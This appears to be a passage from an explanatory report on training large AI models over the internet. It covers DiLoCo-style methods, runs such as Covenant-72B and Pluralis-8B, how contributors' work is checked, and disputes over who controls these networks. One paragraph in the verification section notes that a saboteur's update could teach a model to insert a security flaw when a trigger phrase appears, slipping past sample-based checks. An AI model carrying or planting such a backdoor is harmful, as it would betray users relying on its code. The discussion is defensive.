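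The hospital would still depend on others in some ways. Its chips probably come from Nvidia. It can't inspect the training data, so it has to test whether the model gives outdated doses or handles some patients' notes badly. If it chose Meta's model, its lawyers would have to check whether the license's limit of $20 million a month applied to hospitals, many of which earn more than that. If it chose a Chinese model, a future rule on federal contracts or sensitive infrastructure could force it to switch again.

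The cheapest option may be to stay with the closed service and keep a tested open model ready to use. Half the developers in Mozilla's survey already use both kinds of model. The hospital's records would still go to the AI company, but the hospital could keep working if the company closed its account, and it would have more leverage when renewing the contract.

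## Can large AI models be trained without a large data center?

The hospital would depend less on the companies that release open models if other people could pool their computers to train new models. Small companies and volunteers have already trained models of up to 72 billion parameters over the internet. But the best of these models does about as well on standard tests as one Meta released in 2023, and the largest training runs of 2026 used roughly 2,000 times as much compute as its training did.

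### Why training needs fast links

In the simplest kind of large training run, every chip holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the text. It calculates a small adjustment to each parameter that would have improved the model's predictions. The chips then average their adjustments and apply the result, so their copies stay identical. They do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

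Cables inside a data center carry tens or hundreds of gigabytes a second between chips. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, more than a thousand times slower. At that speed, chips training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 in the ordinary way would be idle nearly all the time. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that the training would take about 5,000 years.

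They also have to wait for the slowest machine. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) give the example of Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which was trained on 16,384 chips. Unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Meta could restart from a saved copy each time, but volunteers' machines come and go every few minutes, so a network that restarted whenever one left would make little progress.

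### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

Researchers at Google DeepMind published the best-known solution in 2023. Their method, DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), lets participants work alone for long periods:

1. Every participant starts with the same copy of the model and a different share of the text.
2. Each trains its own copy for many steps, such as 500, without contacting the others.
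3. Each subtracts the old parameters from its new ones to find out how much they changed.
4. The participants average these changes and use the average to update the shared model. This "outer" update has momentum, so a parameter that has moved the same way for several rounds moves a little further.
5. Everyone takes a copy of the updated model and starts again.

Suppose a parameter starts at 10. After 500 steps, it is 9.0 in one participant's copy and 9.4 in another's. The changes are −1.0 and −0.6, which average −0.8, so the shared value becomes 9.2. If earlier rounds had also lowered it, momentum would push it slightly below 9.2.

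A model with 10 billion parameters takes up 20 gigabytes at two bytes each. Sending it over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection takes 160 seconds. If each step needs 10 seconds of computing, a participant who sends a full update after every step spends 94% of the time waiting. Sending an update every 500 steps instead reduces the wait to an average of 0.32 seconds per step, or about 3% of the time.

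*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested whether copies trained separately for so long can still be averaged into a good model, using eight participants and a model of 150 million parameters. The resulting model had a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same amount of text and time. Lower perplexity means a model predicts text better. Waiting 1,000 steps between exchanges instead of 50 made perplexity only 2.9% worse. But the largest model tested had 400 million parameters, which was tiny even by 2023 standards.

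Later methods send less each time. SparseLoCo divides the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Each number sent takes 2 bits for a rough value and 12 bits for its position, so a block needs 896 bits instead of 131,072, about 146 times fewer. Participants add what they left out to the next round's changes, so small changes that keep going in the same direction eventually get sent. Another method, Streaming DiLoCo, sends part of the model while training continues.

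These savings make training less efficient. Epoch AI reports that going from one participant to eight with DiLoCo is equivalent to losing a third of the compute. If that pattern continued, a network of 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as a single data center to train an equally good model.

### The largest runs so far

The table shows four models trained from scratch over the internet. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text, and the compute figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B are calculated from that rate. The scores are for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing would get about 25%.

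| Model and developer | Date | Parameters | Operations | Participants | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect | Late 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 approved groups of machines at once | 32.7% |
| Consilience, Nous Research's Psyche network | 2025 | 40 billion | 3 × 10²³ | Approved participants only | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B, Covenant AI's Templar network | March 2026 | 72 billion | 5 × 10²³ | At least 70 in all, up to 20 per round | 67.1% |
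| Pluralis-8B, Pluralis Research | June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 3 × 10²² | 330 outside machines in all, about 60 at once | |

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, tested the first three models and Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023, which scored 65.6%. They admit that the comparison isn't fully controlled. Covenant-72B's training ended with a selection of instructions, code and math, which may have helped it on exams, but the training used only about half as much text as Llama 2's. Each round consisted of 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of exchanging updates, so participants spent little time waiting on slow connections.

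INTELLECT-1 scored low because its developers had very little compute. Epoch AI found it about as capable as a small Qwen model that Alibaba had trained with a similar amount of compute at around the same time, so the low score doesn't mean that training over the internet ruined it. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, released a few months earlier, had used about 600 times as much compute. Covenant-72B used about 1/2,000 of the compute of the largest runs of its year, and Pluralis-8B used less than 1/30,000.

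The gap with other open models is much smaller. Training DeepSeek-V3.2 took an estimated nine times as many operations as training Covenant-72B. A network that grew tenfold could do that much computation, but to produce a comparable model it would also need DeepSeek's skill in choosing data and refining the trained model.

Prime Intellect's later models show how the word "decentralized" can mislead. For INTELLECT-2, more than 800 machines on the internet produced worked answers to problems, and the company used the scored answers to improve QwQ-32B, a model that Alibaba had already trained and released. Scattered machines suit this work because each can write answers on its own for a long time, even with a slightly outdated copy of the model. But the project still needed Alibaba's model to start from. INTELLECT-3 was a larger project of the same general kind, but Prime Intellect ran it in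 a centralized setting.

### Fitting a model onto home computers

With DiLoCo, every participant needs enough memory to hold the whole model. Training typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the computer stores recent adjustments as well as the parameters themselves. A 72-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 1,150 gigabytes, while a good gaming graphics card has 24 or 32. Covenant AI let people join without anyone's approval, but it expected each participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data center chips. Few people could afford that, because eight B200s cost several hundred thousand dollars.

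Pluralis instead split its model up. Its system, Agora, has seven consecutive stages, each holding a few of the model's layers. Each piece of text passes through one machine at each stage, and the corrections travel back along the same route. Pluralis designed the model so that the data passed between stages is about a hundredth of the usual size.

Several machines hold copies of the same stage, and these copies must stay similar. Each layer has about 310 million parameters, which would take 50 seconds to send over a 200-megabit-per-second connection. The machines therefore average only 5% of their parameters at a time, which takes about 2.5 seconds per layer. They do this every 20 steps, so they average the whole stage every 400 steps.

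Contributors needed a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, and more than half used Nvidia's RTX 4090 or 5090 gaming cards. Over 40 days, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, but the run kept going. It processed 63% as much text as a conventional cluster with the same rated computing power would have. The model's errors were slightly higher than those in a shorter comparison run on a dedicated cluster. The comparison run used the same compression, so it shows that unreliable machines did little harm, but not how much the compression reduced quality.

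Avraham and colleagues argue that larger models would be easier to train without a large data center. Doubling the width of every layer would double the data the machines send but quadruple the computing they do, so the connections would slow them down less. The argument is sound for wider layers, but larger models may also need more stages, and each one adds another trip across the internet.

### How can a network check strangers' work?

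Someone who joins a training run might send back random numbers to collect a reward, copy another participant's work or try to damage the model. Early volunteer projects avoided the problem by choosing whom to trust. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes one in which volunteers did in 22 days what would have taken a standard eight-chip server more than three months. The organizers admitted only people on an approved list and assumed that all the volunteers' calculations were correct.

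Covenant AI used a scoring system called Gauntlet. A program called a validator measures the shared model's errors on a small sample of text, applies one participant's update and measures the errors again. If the errors fall, the participant's score rises. To catch people who copy someone else's update, the validator also compares the improvement on the text it assigned to that participant with the improvement on other text. Training on the assigned text should improve the model more on that text, so a participant whose update helps more on the other text gets a negative score.

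Checking every update this way would take too long, so the validator samples a few participants each round and keeps a running ranking, much like chess ratings. It also scales down unusually large updates so that no participant can dominate the average. About 24 participants were submitting work at any time, and the validator accepted work from an average of 17 of them.

Gauntlet is well suited to catching laziness, but sabotage is harder to detect. An update could improve the model on ordinary text while training it to insert a security flaw when a particular phrase appears. A test on a small sample of ordinary text would probably miss that.

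Pluralis relied more on controlling who could join. Its software checked that each newcomer was running an unmodified copy of the program and had a fast enough connection, then issued a short-lived digital credential, so Pluralis could remove a participant by refusing to renew their credential.

### Who controls the networks?

Both companies called their runs "permissionless", but they kept control of important parts:

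| | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the text and the training settings? | Covenant AI | Pluralis |
| Who could join? | Anyone on the Bittensor network with enough chips | Anyone who passed Pluralis's checks, if one of 60 places was free |
| Who decided whose work counted? | The validator | Pluralis's own machines, which did all the averaging |
| Where did the shared files sit? | Cloudflare's cloud storage | Cloud storage |

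Pluralis also ran the first and last stages of its model, which together had 30% of the network's computing power when the run was at its fastest, and supplied four machines in each of the five middle stages. Avraham and colleagues write that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". Their goal is a system that needs no central organizer. People tried to join from 612 internet addresses and Pluralis let in 208 of them, so the run was not limited by a lack of interest.

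Contributors have to buy chips and electricity, so a large network probably has to pay them. Covenant AI did this through Bittensor, a blockchain that issues its own currency, TAO, and divides new coins among projects called subnets. Members of a subnet compete for a share of its coins. This can attract compute without investors or a large company, but the pay depends on what buyers think the coins are worth.

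On 9 April 2026, weeks after Lidin and colleagues described the model, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that three people held the keys needed to upgrade the network, and that Dare said Jacob Steeves, Bittensor's co-founder, effectively controlled the group. Dare also accused Steeves of cutting off the subnets' new coins and selling tokens to pressure the company. TAO fell 15% within two hours.

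Steeves replied the next day, "I do not have the ability to suspend emissions." He said he had sold less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams, and that his sales had affected the subnets' income just as anyone else's would. But he didn't respond to the accusation that he controlled the upgrades, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). *The Bittensor Schism*, from TAO Daily, an outlet that covers the network, put the subnets' losses at roughly $300 million and asked whether Dare was a whistleblower or had abandoned his investors.

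Outsiders can't easily tell who was right about the coins. Either way, contributors to the largest training run of its kind depended on two founders staying on good terms, much as DigiCash's customers had depended on David Chaum. The finished model stayed available after the quarrel because Covenant AI had published it under a license that lets anyone use it.

Pluralis has proposed a different way to pay contributors. Each would hold only part of a model, and the network would prevent anyone from collecting all the parts, so the contributors could charge for using the model and share the income. This might provide steadier income than issuing coins, but it would give up much of what makes an open-weight model useful. A hospital, for example, couldn't keep its own copy and would depend on the network instead of a company.

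### How much further could they grow?

Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that there is "no core technical blocker" to decentralized training. Epoch AI largely agrees. It thinks developers could train much larger models by combining existing ways of saving bandwidth, though few people have tested the combinations. But it doubts that decentralized networks can gather enough chips.

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in decentralized training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while that of the largest conventional runs has recently grown fivefold a year. If both trends held, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years. But the 20-fold average includes years when these runs were tiny. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 had some 16 months earlier. That is roughly fivefold growth a year, about the same as for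 the largest conventional runs, so at that rate the gap would never close.

Epoch AI used two older networks to estimate how large decentralized training networks could become. Folding@home, whose volunteers donated computing time to study proteins, could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days at its peak. That is 40 times what Covenant-72B took, but only a fiftieth of a leading run of 2026. Bitcoin's miners own about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI could pay for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI thinks decentralized training networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, but it doesn't expect them to catch up with the leading runs this decade.

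The lower figure seems to me a more realistic guide to what volunteers would contribute, and the higher one to what payment could attract. Folding@home's volunteers could work on separate problems without exchanging updates. Bitcoin grew so large because mining paid, and its miners ended up in a few big pools. A training network that paid equally well might attract professional data center owners rather than people with gaming cards.

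### Large companies can use the same methods

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between communities that train models over the internet and large companies that connect their own data centers. Both benefit from sending less data. Finding 5 or 10 gigawatts of electricity in one place is hard, so a company might prefer to split a training run among several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, though Epoch AI expects companies to build bigger single sites first. Microsoft and Google are already connecting large data centers, and a company that owns both the buildings and the cables between them doesn't have to rely on strangers, gaming cards or home internet connections.

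The methods could still make training harder for governments to control. Officials can easily find and inspect a huge data center, but not thousands of small machines in different countries. Epoch AI expects this to limit which models governments can regulate. For now, a government could stop most of these training runs by acting against the small company that organizes each one.

People who want a public alternative to the big labs may do better with one borrowed cluster than with thousands of home computers. Marin, a project that began at Stanford, started training a 535-billion-parameter model in August 2026 and published its code, data recipe and failed experiments as it went. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that the run was planned to use 11 Nvidia systems with 72 chips each and 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, more than five times as many as Covenant-72B. Anyone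 could watch the run and learn how to repeat it, but they would need a similar amount of compute to do so. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced that the family foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had helped Marin with the compute.
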